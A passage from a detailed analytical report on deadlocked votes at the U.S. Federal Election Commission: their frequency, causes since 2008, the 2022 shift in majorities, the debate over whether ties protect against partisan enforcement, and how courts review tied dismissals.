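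Some of the 24 cases involved ties over smaller questions, such as the use of a mailing list or the disclaimers on a candidate's advertising. In another case, the commission had to refund a penalty that Arjinderpal Sekhon, a former congressional candidate, had already paid.

Another way to test Moore's claim is to look at the cases in which the general counsel recommended finding reason to believe. The FEC's answers to the House committee give totals for several subjects, including coordination, in which an outside group arranges its spending with a candidate and the law treats the money as a contribution.

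| Subject | Period | Cases with a recommendation | Cases with a finding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate contributions | 2010–2023 | 81 | 49 | 60% |
| Money from foreign nationals | 2012–2023 | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| Coordination with candidates | 2010–2023 | 59 | 7 | 12% |
| Donald Trump, his committees or his family | June 2015–February 2025 | 32 | 0 | 0% |

The commission found reason to believe in most of the corporate cases that its lawyers recommended pursuing, but in only about one in eight of the coordination cases. An overall average hides such large differences between subjects. Coordination matters because limits on contributions mean little if a candidate can direct the spending of a group that has no such limits. The cases in which the commission did not find reason to believe were not necessarily ties, since it can also reject a recommendation by four votes or more.

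The commissioners also agree more readily on settlements than on investigations. In cases closed in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the commission approved 10 of the general counsel's 45 recommendations to investigate and 56 of the 77 recommendations to negotiate an early settlement. Staff usually recommend an early settlement when the violation is already clear. The blocs disagree much more about whether to investigate an allegation that the complainant cannot prove.

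This pattern supports Moore's reply. Because disagreement is concentrated in large, novel cases, the overall rate is a poor measure of what is at stake. The pattern does not show which bloc was right, however, because such cases also raise more doubts about the evidence or the legal theory, and commissioners with those doubts will naturally vote against investigating.

### Fines, caseload and delay

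Ravel also reported that civil penalties in matters under review fell from more than $5.5 million in fiscal year 2006 to $595,424 in fiscal year 2016. California's campaign finance agency imposed nearly $900,000 in fines in 2016.

Other things being equal, more ties should mean lower fines, even in cases the commission settles. Ravel argued that commissioners who wanted to hold a violator fully accountable often had to accept a finding on a minor infraction or a much smaller penalty, because the alternative was no enforcement. Some of these compromises would not appear in a count of ties.

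But annual totals also depend on which violations come to light, and a few large cases can dominate them. According to the FEC's *Testimony Before the Committee on House Administration* (2023), seven settlements over foreign money between September 2016 and September 2023 came to $1,974,000, an average of about $282,000. Two more settlements of that size would have nearly doubled the total for 2016. The fall in fines is consistent with the rise in ties, but two years' totals are not enough to determine how much of the fall the ties caused.

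The number of closed cases is an even weaker measure of deadlock, because a tied case also counts as closed once the commissioners close the file. The FEC closed 248 matters under review in 2021, 235 in 2022, 110 in 2023 and 162 in 2024. The first two totals were high partly because the commission had regained its quorum in December 2020, after more than a year in which it could hardly vote. In both of those years, most of the cases it discussed had at least one tie.

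Cases have also taken longer. The agency aims to resolve them within 15 months, and it did so for 68% of cases in fiscal year 2017 but only 34% in 2021, according to the FEC's *Responses to Questions from the Committee on House Administration* (2022). The agency attributed part of the drop to the missing quorum. It had also lost staff while its caseload grew. Pending enforcement cases averaged 140 in fiscal years 2007 to 2011 and 304 in 2017 to 2021. Over roughly a decade, the number of enforcement staff fell by 37%, and the load on each enforcement lawyer rose from 3.9 cases to 13.9.

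Much of the delay came before cases reached the commissioners for a vote. From fiscal year 2011 to 2017, excluding one unusual year, the general counsel's staff took a yearly average of 116 days or less to send the commissioners a first report on a case. From 2018, the yearly average ranged from 142 to 233 days. Ties can prolong a case after that, as the repeated motions over the super PAC contributions did. But on February 7, 2025, shortly before the commission lost its quorum again, only 15 of its 195 pending enforcement cases were waiting for the commissioners to act, and the average wait for those was 14 days.

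## Why did ties become common after 2007?

The commission has had its party cap and four-vote rule since 1976, yet ties on enforcement stayed rare for the next three decades. The even split makes ties possible, but it cannot explain why they became common after 2007, because it did not change.

Whether the commission ties depends mainly on two of its six members. Suppose the commissioners stand in a line from most to least willing to enforce the law, with the three Democrats at one end and the three Republicans at the other. Four votes for an investigation must include the Republican most willing to enforce the law, and four votes for dismissal must include the Democrat least willing to. The commission can act if those two agree and ties if they disagree, however extreme the other four are.

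This simplification does not fit real commissioners in every case, but it explains how a few appointments can quickly change the tie rate, even if the law stays the same and the parties' positions have barely changed.

### The jump in 2008

The commission lost its quorum at the end of 2007, while President George W. Bush and the Senate's Democratic majority fought over nominees. The fight ended on June 24, 2008, when the Senate confirmed five commissioners, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization. Three of them, Donald McGahn, Caroline Hunter and Matthew Petersen, were Republicans new to the commission.

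In a 2013 investigation, the Center for Public Integrity counted the votes at open and closed meetings on which fewer than four commissioners agreed, whether because of ties or absences. The share was 7% in 2007 and nearly 32% in 2008 after the new members arrived. It was about 36% in 2012 and 41% in the first half of 2013. Some of the jump may have come from difficult cases that piled up during the six months without a quorum, but that would not explain why the rate rose further after the commissioners had cleared the backlog.

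The best evidence on the earlier commission comes from *The Devil We Know?* (Franz 2012), a study that first appeared in 2009. It coded 747 enforcement cases that the FEC had posted online by the summer of 2006, most of them about the elections of 1996 to 2004. When all six seats were filled, the commissioners held 1,342 votes in these cases, of which 739 were unanimous and only 32 split three to three. In 13 of those 32 ties, at least one member of each party broke with their party, whereas every deadlocked case of 2008–09 split along party lines.

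*The Toothless Tiger*, a 2022 conference paper by the political scientist Karen Sebold, covers 3,761 commission decisions in 1,981 cases between December 2002 and December 2020. Sebold counted a decision as a consensus if at least four commissioners voted for it. She grouped the decisions by who was serving at the time, which gave 14 panels.

Sebold's main statistical result is that panels with more members reached consensus more often, with the number of commissioners accounting for 68% of the variation. This is only weak evidence that empty seats were probably the main cause of the ties, because there are just 14 data points, and three of those are panels with no quorum, which could not decide cases at all. Those three panels also weaken a second result, that consensus rose with the number of Republicans, because each of them had just one Republican.

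Comparing only the panels with all six seats filled is more informative. (The dates here follow from the length of time that Sebold gives for each panel.)

| Full commission | Decisions without four votes in favor |
|---|---|
| December 2002–August 2005 | 5% or less |
| January 2006–March 2007 | 5% or less |
| June 2008–early 2013 | 15–17% |
| October 2013–early 2017 | 28% |

Vacancies cannot explain the difference, because the number of commissioners was the same in all four periods. Vacancies did make agreement harder at other times, as in 2018 and 2019, when the commission had four members and about a third of decisions failed.

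Commissioners who stay on after their terms expire are also an unlikely cause. Four were doing so in late 2013, according to the Center for Public Integrity, but the jump in ties came just after the Senate had confirmed a new group. One of the four, the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, had served since December 2002 and spent five years on a commission that seldom tied before the jump. Holdovers may still have prolonged the conflict by keeping the same people in place.

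### What the new members believed

McGahn considered political spending a form of free speech and opposed most regulation of it. He, Hunter and Petersen became friends and formed a united front, especially against efforts to make politically active nonprofits name their donors. "I came here to work, to change the way the place thinks," McGahn told the Center for Public Integrity after resigning in 2013. The Democrats, led by Weintraub, wanted a strong regulator that would check the influence of corporations and wealthy donors.

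McGahn thought the commission was bringing itself into line with federal courts, which were striking down restrictions on political money, and he did not consider the ties a breakdown. Another commissioner confirmed in 2008 argued similarly in Roll Call's *FEC Enforces Law as It Is* (2009) that most deadlocks came in the hardest cases, where the law was least clear and the threat to political speech was greatest.

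The Republicans also had a reason to stay united, since a tie gave them much of what they wanted. In an article excerpted in Political Wire's *FEC Rules By Not Acting* (2014), The New York Times counted more than 200 split votes in the six years to August 2014 and described the result as a growing body of "unofficial law."

Still, a tie requires two opposing blocs, and the Democrats also gained a new member, Cynthia Bauerly, in 2008. Counting "no" votes does not show which side changed, because Republicans vote no on motions to investigate and Democrats vote no on motions to dismiss. How consistently each party's commissioners vote together is better evidence. In *Partisan Trends in the Federal Election Commission*, Nicholas Foley, a student working with Franz, extended the voting data to cover 1990 to 2021. Foley found that the commissioners then serving voted with their parties more consistently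 than their predecessors had, and that this was far more true of Republicans than of Democrats. Together with McGahn's own account of his aims, this suggests, but does not prove, that the Republican side changed more.

### Citizens United and legal uncertainty

The share of failed votes jumped in 2008, before the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* in January 2010 that corporations may spend unlimited money on elections if they do so independently of candidates. The decision and the super PACs that followed raised many new questions about disclosure and coordination, but they could not have started the rise in ties.

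The law had begun to shift before that, when the Court protected some advertisements that ran close to an election in *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007). But legal uncertainty alone had not produced many ties in the past. Franz's data cover the fights of the 1990s and early 2000s over unlimited donations to parties and over "issue ads," which praised or attacked candidates without openly asking for votes. Much of the law was unsettled then, but commissioners tied on just 2.4% of their votes at full strength.

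Unclear law is more likely to produce ties when the two blocs resolve doubts in opposite ways. After 2008, one bloc generally treated a gap in the rules as a reason to leave people alone, while the other treated it as a reason to investigate. *Citizens United* probably increased the number of cases that the rules didn't clearly cover, which would help explain why the tie rate kept climbing.

### Polarization and party leaders

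Democrats and Republicans in Washington had been growing apart for decades, and the commission showed signs of this before 2008. Franz estimated that the number of "yes" votes on a typical motion fell by about half a vote between 1996 and 2006. Part of that decline may have come from the two quicker programs for simple cases, which began in 2000 and left the commissioners with harder ones. Either way, the decline was slow and produced few ties, so it does not explain why failed votes quadrupled within a year.

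Polarization alone does not stop an agency from acting either. According to *Partisan Balance with Bite*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, more than half of the federal government's multimember agencies limit how many members can come from one party, but these limits generally allow one party a bare majority, so the agencies can still make decisions when the parties disagree.

Party leaders are the most plausible link between the wider conflict and the commission. The custom that lets them suggest nominees is older than the rise in ties, so it cannot be the only cause. The change was in what Mitch McConnell, who became the Senate Republican leader in 2007, wanted from that custom. He had gone to the Supreme Court to challenge the campaign finance law of 2002. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) blames the deadlocks on McConnell's practice of confirming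 commissioners who fundamentally opposed the laws they were supposed to enforce.

The Campaign Legal Center advocates stricter regulation, and McConnell's supporters would describe the same commissioners as defenders of the First Amendment. Under either description, these members arrived with settled views. Internal documents described on Election Law Blog, which the law professor Rick Hasen runs, showed that party lawyers and at least one member of Congress also encouraged commissioners on both sides in their disputes. The documents revealed no apparent attempts at improper influence.

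A combination of several of these causes fits the timing best. Polarization made leaders less interested in conciliatory nominees, the custom let them act on that preference, and several seats changed hands at once in 2008. Because the commission was evenly split, the resulting disagreement led to ties.

### Party loyalty or one view of the law?

Commissioners might block cases to protect their own party, or because they apply the same view of the law to everyone. Either motive would produce party-line votes, but the beneficiaries would differ.

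Franz tested for favoritism by estimating how often at least one commissioner from a given party dissented, meaning failed to vote "yes," depending on who had accused whom. When a Republican complaint against a Democrat led to a fine, the chance of a Democratic dissent was 39%. When a Democratic complaint against a Republican led to a fine, it was 18%. Republican commissioners dissented at about the same rate in both situations, 22% and 20%. But when the case ended without a fine, they dissented 28% of the time if the accused was a Democrat and 15% if the accused was a Republican.

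Franz called this a clear partisan pattern. Most of it is what favoritism would produce, since Democrats objected to fining Democrats and Republicans objected to letting Democrats go unfined. But Democrats also dissented more often when a Democrat escaped a fine (38%) than when a Republican did (22%), which fits favoritism less well. The figures count absences and recusals as dissents.

Franz also checked whether commissioners of both parties were protecting the politicians who control the agency's budget and appointments. Incumbents and national party committees were less likely to pay fines than challengers and state parties. But commissioners were more divided on cases involving incumbents and national committees than on other cases, whereas an agreement to protect them should have produced unusual unity. Franz thought it more likely that experienced campaigners make fewer mistakes.

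These data end in 2006, so they provide little evidence about the motives of later blocs. In the ties of 2008–09, the Democrats always voted for more enforcement, which suggests that the blocs were not mainly protecting their own parties. If they had been, Republicans should sometimes have pressed to investigate a Democrat while the Democrats resisted. A news report quoted on Election Law Blog likewise noted that Republican appointees had blocked enforcement in cases involving both parties.

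Party loyalty may still affect some cases. The commission opened none of the Trump cases that its lawyers recommended pursuing, which either party loyalty or a shared opposition to regulation could explain. But opposition to regulation explains more of the voting since 2008 than party loyalty does, and some of the clearest evidence comes from decisions in which the commission did not tie.

### The Democrat who supplied a fourth vote

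In 2022 President Joe Biden chose Dara Lindenbaum, a Democratic campaign lawyer, to replace Steven Walther, the independent who had often voted with the Democrats. Lindenbaum had worked for Stacey Abrams, a prominent Georgia Democrat. She told senators that she intended to be "a consensus builder," according to an article on Senator Hyde-Smith's website. The Senate confirmed her 54 to 38, and she took office that August.

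Lindenbaum soon voted with the three Republicans to close cases that had stalled after ties. Former commissioner Ann Ravel thought Lindenbaum was probably trying to keep her promise of bipartisanship. Ravel predicted in The Daily Beast's *She's Trying to Fix the FEC. She May Be Breaking It More* that Lindenbaum would be "sorely disappointed" by the Republicans' unwillingness to enforce the law.

The four then went further and began to loosen the rules. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the Republicans had never been able to do this with tied votes, and that a proposal to relax the rules on party fundraising had been stuck since 2015.

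The Campaign Legal Center counted more than 30 deregulatory decisions by the new majority in about two years. The list reflects the group's own idea of what counts as deregulation, but these 4–2 decisions are typical:

| Person or group | What the majority decided |
|---|---|
| Maggie for NH, a Democratic Senate campaign | Fundraising texts to people who had signed up for them were not "public communications," which eased limits on coordination |
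| Allen Blue, a progressive donor | A donor could give to candidates through a trust without being named as the source, if the trustees chose the recipients |
| Nevadans for Reproductive Freedom, an abortion-rights group | Federal candidates could raise unlimited money for a state ballot measure |
| Eric Greitens, a Republican Senate candidate | It dismissed a complaint that Greitens's state campaign had subsidized his federal one |
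| Last Best Place PAC, funded almost entirely by a Democratic nonprofit | It dismissed a complaint over an unreported advertisement attacking a Republican Senate candidate |

The decision with the largest immediate effect concerned door-to-door canvassing. Texas Majority PAC, a state committee that works to elect Democrats, wanted to pay canvassers and plan their work with federal candidates. Spending coordinated with candidates normally counts as a contribution.

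The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2024-01*, issued on March 20, 2024, found that the canvassing fell outside two rules. The first, on coordinated communications, applied in this case only if the leaflets and scripts were "public communications." That term includes broadcasts, newspapers, mass mailings, telephone banks and other "general public political advertising." The commission reasoned that advertisers typically pay to reach an audience somebody else has built, such as a newspaper's readers. Texas Majority PAC would choose the voters itself, and its canvassers would speak to them face to face, so the canvassing was not public advertising.

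The second rule covers other coordinated spending, but the commission had long read it as excluding money spent on communications. Leaflets and scripts are communications, though not public ones, so the cost of producing and distributing them did not count as a contribution under either rule. But the commission said that if the group gave a candidate the data it collected from voters for less than the market price, the discount would be a contribution.

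In June 2024, Shane Goldmacher described the new majority in the New York Times report *A Democrat, Siding With the G.O.P., Is Removing Limits on Political Cash*. Lindenbaum told him that she was following the law and formalizing what campaigns already did. She said the commission should not stretch the law to cover "activities that we find to be bad or icky." Marc Elias, the Democratic lawyer who had sought the opinions on canvassing, text messages and ballot measures, praised her for giving campaigns clear guidance. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, called her votes a surrender.

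The Republican commissioners' approval of the canvassing opinion is hard to explain as simple party loyalty. A Democratic group requested the opinion, and the FEC's record of the request, *AO 2024-01* (2024), lists two comments from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee. According to Goldmacher, that committee lobbied against some of the looser rules that Elias wanted.

The opinion also helped Republicans. Trump's campaign used it to share work with outside groups, including America PAC, which Elon Musk founded. James Blair, one of the campaign's directors, said the opinion allowed the campaign "to gain more benefit from soft money enterprises," meaning groups that raise money outside the federal limits. Canvassers funded by Musk reportedly knocked on close to 11 million doors, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

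A federal court may set the opinion aside, as the Campaign Legal Center and CREW asked it to do on May 6, 2026. In the complaint, Campaign Legal Center (2026) argues that the commission conceded the payments were "expenditures," and that the law treats every expenditure coordinated with a candidate as a contribution. This objection is serious because the opinion depends on a gap between two regulations rather than on an exemption that Congress wrote.

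### How much one member can change

Replacing one member in 2022 was enough to create a working majority on questions that had divided the commission for years, even though polarization had not eased, the law was no clearer, and the commission's structure was the same. The new member, Lindenbaum, did not need to share her three Republican colleagues' politics to vote with them. Sean Cooksey, one of the three, doubted that he and Lindenbaum agreed on "a single mainstream policy issue," but said that both found the campaign finance system burdensome and often unfair.

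Lindenbaum's arrival did not end the ties. The commissioners still deadlocked on some enforcement and litigation matters in 2024 (Parks, Lawlor and Garrahan, 2025, *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground In '24*). Lindenbaum was more permissive than the other Democrats, but she did not always side with the Republicans. In the Georgia case that June, she voted with the other Democrats to investigate.

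The direction of the change depended on the independent-minded member's party. A Democrat who is skeptical of regulation makes it easier to dismiss cases and relax rules, while a Republican who is open to enforcement makes it easier to investigate. In February 2021, Allen Dickerson, a Republican, joined three colleagues from the other side in a 4–1 vote to open an investigation involving a pro-Trump group, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP unity on FEC shattered, future uncertain* (2021). If Dickerson had crossed over as regularly as Lindenbaum later did, the commission would also have tied less often, but critics of the ties would have been much happier with the results.

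## Is a tie a failure of the commission or its purpose?

Defenders of the commission used to say it hardly ever tied. A 2008 Roll Call article dismissed talk of a deadlocked agency as "a fantasy." Once ties became common, defenders relied more on the argument that the commission is supposed to tie when the parties cannot agree that somebody broke the law. Bradley Smith (2024), in *FEC shows how (and why) bipartisanship can still work*, called ties "a feature, not a bug." Smith, a Republican, served on the commission from 2000 to 2005 and founded the Institute for Free Speech. Critics reply that Congress created the agency to enforce the law, and that a commission that cannot do so has failed.

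### Why a case should need a vote from the other side

The defense of ties starts with the fact that the FEC regulates money that pays for political speech. The Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment applies most urgently to speech during a campaign, and the Institute for Free Speech and Smith opened a joint court brief with that statement (Institute for Free Speech, 2026). An investigation can also hurt respondents who did nothing wrong, because they may have to pay lawyers and hand over internal documents. On this view, wrongly opening a case may do more harm than wrongly dropping one.

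Smith asks whether a Democratic candidate would want their case handled by a commission with a majority chosen by Donald Trump, or whether an anti-abortion group would want its case handled by one with a majority chosen by Joe Biden. Even a fair decision by such a majority would look like an attack on the opposition. In 2015 the Institute for Free Speech pointed to President Nixon, whose Justice Department brought criminal campaign finance charges against his critics and threatened The New York Times with charges if it published advertisements attacking him.

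Under the four-vote rule, therefore, each side must persuade at least one member of the other before the government can penalize anyone. If the evidence is strong and the law is clear, that should be possible. If none of the three opponents is convinced, the case is probably doubtful, and the commission should drop it. The 2026 brief compared keeping such a case pending to an appeals judge delaying a ruling until a colleague died or retired.

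This view predates the rise in ties. In the early 2000s, Smith and Hoersting, a commissioner and his aide, concluded that the FEC's greater problem might be enforcing the law too much. If they were right, commissioners should have blocked more cases in those years, so the rarity of ties did not show that the commission was working well.

One weakness in the comparison with judges is that commissioners vote on reason to believe before any investigation. According to the brief, they vote only after the general counsel's office has completed its investigation. Brennan Center for Justice (2024), in a brief filed with seven election law scholars, noted that career staff at most agencies may begin looking into a possible violation on their own. The FEC's staff cannot, so commissioners who tie on reason to believe have nothing like the trial record that an appeals court has.

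### What critics say the ties cost

Trevor Potter, a Republican who chaired the commission in 1994 and later founded the Campaign Legal Center, remembers commissioners reaching agreement under the same six-seat structure. Before a vote on a complaint against a Democratic member of Congress, a Democratic colleague promised to vote with him but added, "you better vote with me next time, when it's one of yours," and Potter did. Another Republican voted for an enforcement action while hoping the commission would lose in court, because he thought the law was probably unconstitutional. In *Money, Politics, and the Crippling of the FEC* (2017), Potter said that the even split was supposed to make commissioners treat both parties fairly, and that they left changing the law to Congress and the courts.

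Potter thinks the commissioners who arrived in 2008 no longer shared that idea of the job. The blocs now disagreed over "whether to penalize anyone." On the radio program The Diane Rehm Show (2015), Ann Ravel, then a Democratic commissioner, agreed that the two sides had different ideas of the agency's mission. She said the commission was enforcing the law only in "the most egregious and obvious cases."

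A tie is good evidence of a weak case only if the commissioners who opposed enforcement were open to persuasion. A commissioner who considers a rule unwise or unconstitutional may vote against enforcing it however strong the evidence is. But Robert Bauer, a Democratic election lawyer who had practiced before the agency for 27 years, told the Senate that much of the criticism ignored good-faith differences over what the statute meant, though he said some of it was justified.

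Critics also argue that campaigns learn from ties which rules they can safely break. Potter quoted a campaign lawyer who told The Washington Post in 2016 that there had been "virtually no enforcement" of the law. The Brennan Center warned of a "culture of impunity." Holman and Winchester argue that ties on advisory opinions add to the problem by leaving candidates "pretty much on their own" in guessing how the commission will apply the law. Potter also argued that other agencies cannot step in when the FEC does nothing, because it has exclusive power over most civil cases.

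By Potter's count, fines for serious violations fell from $21.3 million in the eight years to 2008 to $4.5 million in the next eight. Those totals are more convincing than a comparison of two single years, though court decisions that narrowed the law may explain part of the drop. The evidence that campaigns responded by breaking more rules is weaker. It is mostly examples and lawyers' opinions, and there is no count of violations that were never investigated.

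The Institute for Free Speech answered in 2015 that campaigns would be ignoring the contribution limits and disclosure rules if the FEC had stopped enforcing the law. But they still refused donations above the limit, then $2,700 per election, and reported their donors' names, addresses, occupations and employers. Watchdog groups used those reports in their own work. The Brennan Center for Justice likewise considers the FEC's collection and publication of campaign data vital, even when the agency is otherwise dysfunctional.

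But these are the easiest rules to check, because anyone can add up the contributions in a public report. Finding out whether a candidate secretly planned a super PAC's spending usually takes emails, bank records and testimony. The commission seldom investigates such questions, as its record on coordination shows. From 2010 to mid-2023, it also accepted only 21% of its staff's recommendations to investigate groups that had allegedly failed to register as political committees, according to the Brennan Center's 2024 brief. So campaigns may obey the basic rules, as the Institute says, even if other rules have little force, as the critics say.

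### A Clinton case and a Trump case

In 2016 the super PAC Correct the Record said it could legally coordinate with Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign as long as it bought no television or online advertising. Clinton's lawyers cited a 2006 FEC rule that exempts material posted online for free. The Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint. Potter described the group as a $9.7 million operation with a paid professional staff, unlike the volunteer bloggers the rule was meant to protect.

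The general counsel recommended finding reason to believe that the super PAC had made illegal contributions and that the campaign had accepted them. The staff thought the internet exemption did not cover the organization's general running costs, such as salaries and polling. Only four commissioners were serving in 2019, and they split two to two. The Democrat Ellen Weintraub and the independent Steven Walther voted for the recommendation. The Republicans, Caroline Hunter and Matthew Petersen, thought the exemption also covered the costs of producing free online material, and saw too little evidence that the group had coordinated the rest of its spending.

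The Republicans' interpretation had some support. When the commission unanimously updated its internet rules a few years later, it kept an exemption for the costs of making freely shared content, according to Smith. It is harder to say how much of a $9.7 million operation can count as such a cost. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the commission had acted contrary to law by not investigating.

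The second case began with the $781 million complaint, which accused Trump's 2020 campaign of hiding who received its money by paying companies tied to it, which then paid others. The general counsel again recommended finding reason to believe, and the commissioners tied. Those who voted to proceed thought that a report naming only a go-between did not show the public where the money went. The Republicans doubted that the law required a campaign to report whom its vendors paid, and invoked prosecutorial discretion. Weintraub published a statement on how they had used that discretion, and a post on Election Law Blog suggested that the Republicans "may have blown it."

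The Republican bloc thus protected a Democratic campaign in one case and a Republican campaign in the other. In the Washington Examiner's *Is FEC deadlock good or not?* (2025), Smith and David Keating, the president of the Institute for Free Speech, wrote that Republican commissioners have often let Democrats off while Democratic commissioners voted to pursue the same Democrats. They concluded that ties mainly reflect disagreement about what the law means.

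The reasons commissioners publish fit this account less well. According to the Brennan Center, the commission or the bloc blocking a case has cited prosecutorial discretion in about two-thirds of decisions to reject the staff's advice since a 2018 court ruling made discretionary dismissals very hard to challenge. CREW's *FEC’s failure to enforce the law must be able to be challenged* describes a tied case against Rick Scott, a Republican Senate candidate, in which three commissioners cited "prudential considerations." Other candidates cannot learn from that phrase what the law permits. The commissioners may still have had a real legal disagreement and added the phrase to protect their decision in court.

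### Do ties prevent partisan prosecution?

Defenders often claim that ties prevent partisan prosecution, produce neutral oversight, and leave the law as Congress wrote it. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, because neither party can open a case alone as long as each party's commissioners are independent of the other side.

Potter and Adav Noti, the Campaign Legal Center's executive director, are critics of the FEC who between them worked there under four presidents. They wrote in The Fulcrum's *The FEC Can’t Do Anything. Congress Should Leave It That Way* (2025) that they had never seen an administration exert undue influence over the agency.

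But the four-vote rule provides this protection whether or not the commission ties. The rule was the same in the decades when ties were rare. Neither the Clinton and Trump cases nor the cases that tied in 2008–09 look like partisan prosecutions that a tie stopped. The rule could still deter abuse without this showing in the votes, because nobody has much reason to propose a partisan case that is certain to fail. The number of ties is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse the rule prevents.

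The protection also covers only the commission's own enforcement. The Institute for Free Speech's main historical example is about the Justice Department under Nixon, and that department still handles criminal cases and is not evenly divided.

Within the agency, the protection depends on commissioners who will resist the president. When Congress was debating the commission, Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat whom Smith and Keating quote, warned that it could become "a tool for harassment by future imperial Presidents." In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the FEC, to follow his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. He also fired Weintraub. Potter and Noti had long urged Congress to keep the commission's seats filled, but now argued that the country was better off with an FEC that could not act than with one that Trump controlled.

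Smith and Keating called this hypocrisy because the Campaign Legal Center had supported an odd number of commissioners, which would have given the president's party a majority. They also asked where Trump would get a fourth vote to punish Democrats, since no more than three commissioners can be Republicans.

The charge of inconsistency is fair, and the critics' alarm is an argument for keeping one party from controlling the agency. But the fourth vote could come from a nominal independent, or from a commissioner of any party who felt bound by the president's order. Trump has also departed from the custom that makes such a vote less likely. In early 2026 he nominated two Republicans and passed over the Democrats' proposed candidate, according to *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*, from Senator Alex Padilla's office.

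Ten former Republican commissioners wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, in November 2026 about those two nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. The signers included Sean Cooksey, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor, who had cast the votes against proceeding in many recent ties. Max Greenwood (2026) quoted the letter at length in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*. The former commissioners defended the bipartisan structure, but wrote that it "protects against partisan administration only when the Commission has a bipartisan quorum." Only two commissioners, both Democrats, were then in office.

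The letter was partly about timing, since Democrats had just won the Senate and could block the nominees "indefinitely" from January. But it also shows what the defenders believe. If the structure's only purpose were to stop one party from punishing the other, an FEC without a quorum would serve it perfectly, since it cannot open a case against anyone. But the former commissioners called the situation "increasingly untenable" because the agency could not do much of its core work. They evidently accept that inaction does harm, and they distinguish a commission that considers a case and ties from one that cannot vote at all.

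In 2025, soon after the commission lost its quorum, Smith and Keating called the loss temporary and not "particularly problematic." By the time of the letter, the commission had lacked a quorum for a year and a half. The Senate Rules Committee approved both nominees on a party-line vote on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). If the full Senate confirms them, the commission will regain its quorum, with two members from each party.

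### Are ties neutral?

Ties since 2008 have been fairly neutral between Democratic and Republican respondents, and even Potter calls the division ideological. But in its November 2026 letter *Congress must ensure FEC nominees are committed to impartiality*, the watchdog group CREW blamed "partisan entrenchment" for making the agency largely ineffective.

A tie over an investigation always favors the bloc that wants less enforcement. Ties can also help one party more than the other, even if commissioners treat every respondent alike. Potter argued in 2017 that leniency toward super PACs and similar groups mostly helped Republicans, because Republican-aligned groups dominated that kind of spending. This advantage can shift as the parties change how they raise money, and Democratic groups have since sought and won looser rules.

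Balance between the parties also does little to protect everyone else. Potter recalled that the Republican and Democratic national committees had jointly requested an advisory opinion. When he began asking questions, one of the nonvoting congressional members interrupted to ask why the commission needed to discuss something both parties wanted.

Congress has also punished the agency for being too even-handed. In the late 1970s the FEC's random audits found many errors in the reports of congressional campaigns. Congress cut off funding for the audits in 1978 and banned them the next year. Later, when Potter proposed that the commission act, a commissioner or staff member would warn him to "remember random audits!" Breaking ties would not prevent this kind of punishment, because the two parties were on the same side.

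One can accept the case for balance and still object to letting a tie decide the outcome. The law professor Dan Tokaji argued, in a paper excerpted on Election Law Blog, that a commission with an odd number of members would let the dominant party use the law against its main rival. He would keep the even number and let federal courts break ties. In *Fixing the FEC*, the Brennan Center's Daniel Weiner preferred five commissioners, with no more than two from either major party and at least one independent.

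### Do ties leave the law as Congress wrote it?

A tie does not change the text of the statute. Smith adds that ties often occur when the law is unclear, in which case the commission has not refused to enforce anything Congress plainly required. But ties have changed what the law requires in practice.

Federal law requires groups that run certain advertisements shortly before an election to report everyone who gave them $1,000 or more. The FEC's regulation narrowed this to people who gave for the purpose of funding such advertisements. In 2010, according to Potter, three commissioners narrowed it further by refusing to enforce the rule unless a donor had given money for a particular advertisement. Groups usually raise money before they make their advertisements, so this reading let most of them avoid naming any donors. Adopting the reading as a regulation would have taken four votes, but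 three commissioners could put it into effect by voting against enforcement.

Ties can also keep regulations out of date. After *Citizens United* in 2010, the commission took nearly five years to get the four votes needed even to propose updating its rules. The blocs disagreed about whether the proposal should raise the question of disclosing who paid for the newly legal spending.

The 2024 tie over joint fundraising had quicker effects. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had been treating advertisements for a single candidate as fundraising appeals, which avoided strict limits on contributions. The Senate Democrats' committee and two Democratic candidates were worried about this practice and asked the commission for an opinion. The Brennan Center concluded that the tie left such committees free to spend far more on promoting candidates.

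Defenders can fairly reply that the commission also makes policy when it enforces the law. If it penalizes someone under a disputed reading of an unclear rule, it settles what the rule means, but that person could not have known the meaning in advance. When the commissioners really are unsure what the law requires, wrongly leaving a respondent alone is fairer than wrongly imposing a penalty.

This argument is weaker when a bloc applies the same reading of the law in case after case, because it is then setting policy, which Congress required four votes to do. In 2013 Potter complained of a belief at the commission that "failing to act is a form of action" (quoted in Caplin & Drysdale, *The Atlantic Quotes Trevor Potter on the FEC's Inaction*, 2013). A formal rule change would give the public a chance to comment and would need at least one vote from the other party. A bloc of three can get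 much of the same effect without either, for as long as its members vote together.

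## What do the courts do with a tied vote?

In principle, a court can stop a bloc of three commissioners from imposing its own reading of the law. Congress let complainants sue when the commission dismisses a complaint, and for about thirty years judges used those suits to make the commissioners behind a tie justify their votes. Since 2018, a bloc has been able to avoid this review by citing prosecutorial discretion. The federal appeals court that created that rule agreed in 2024 to reconsider it.

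### The contrary-to-law suit

Under federal law, "any party aggrieved" by the dismissal of a complaint may ask a court to declare the dismissal contrary to law. A complainant can also sue if the commission has not acted on a complaint within 120 days, so commissioners cannot avoid review by never voting. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue because the agency's decision had denied them information about political spending that they believed the law entitled them to.

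The FEC counts a complainant's 60 days to sue from its notice that the case is over, but Lewicki and Shklovsky, the two Georgia voters, cite a 1995 appeals ruling that counted them from the day of the vote. The difference matters more now that a vote to close a file takes effect only after 30 days, because a complainant who relies on the later deadline could miss the earlier one. The two voters sued 58 days after the vote, which met both deadlines.

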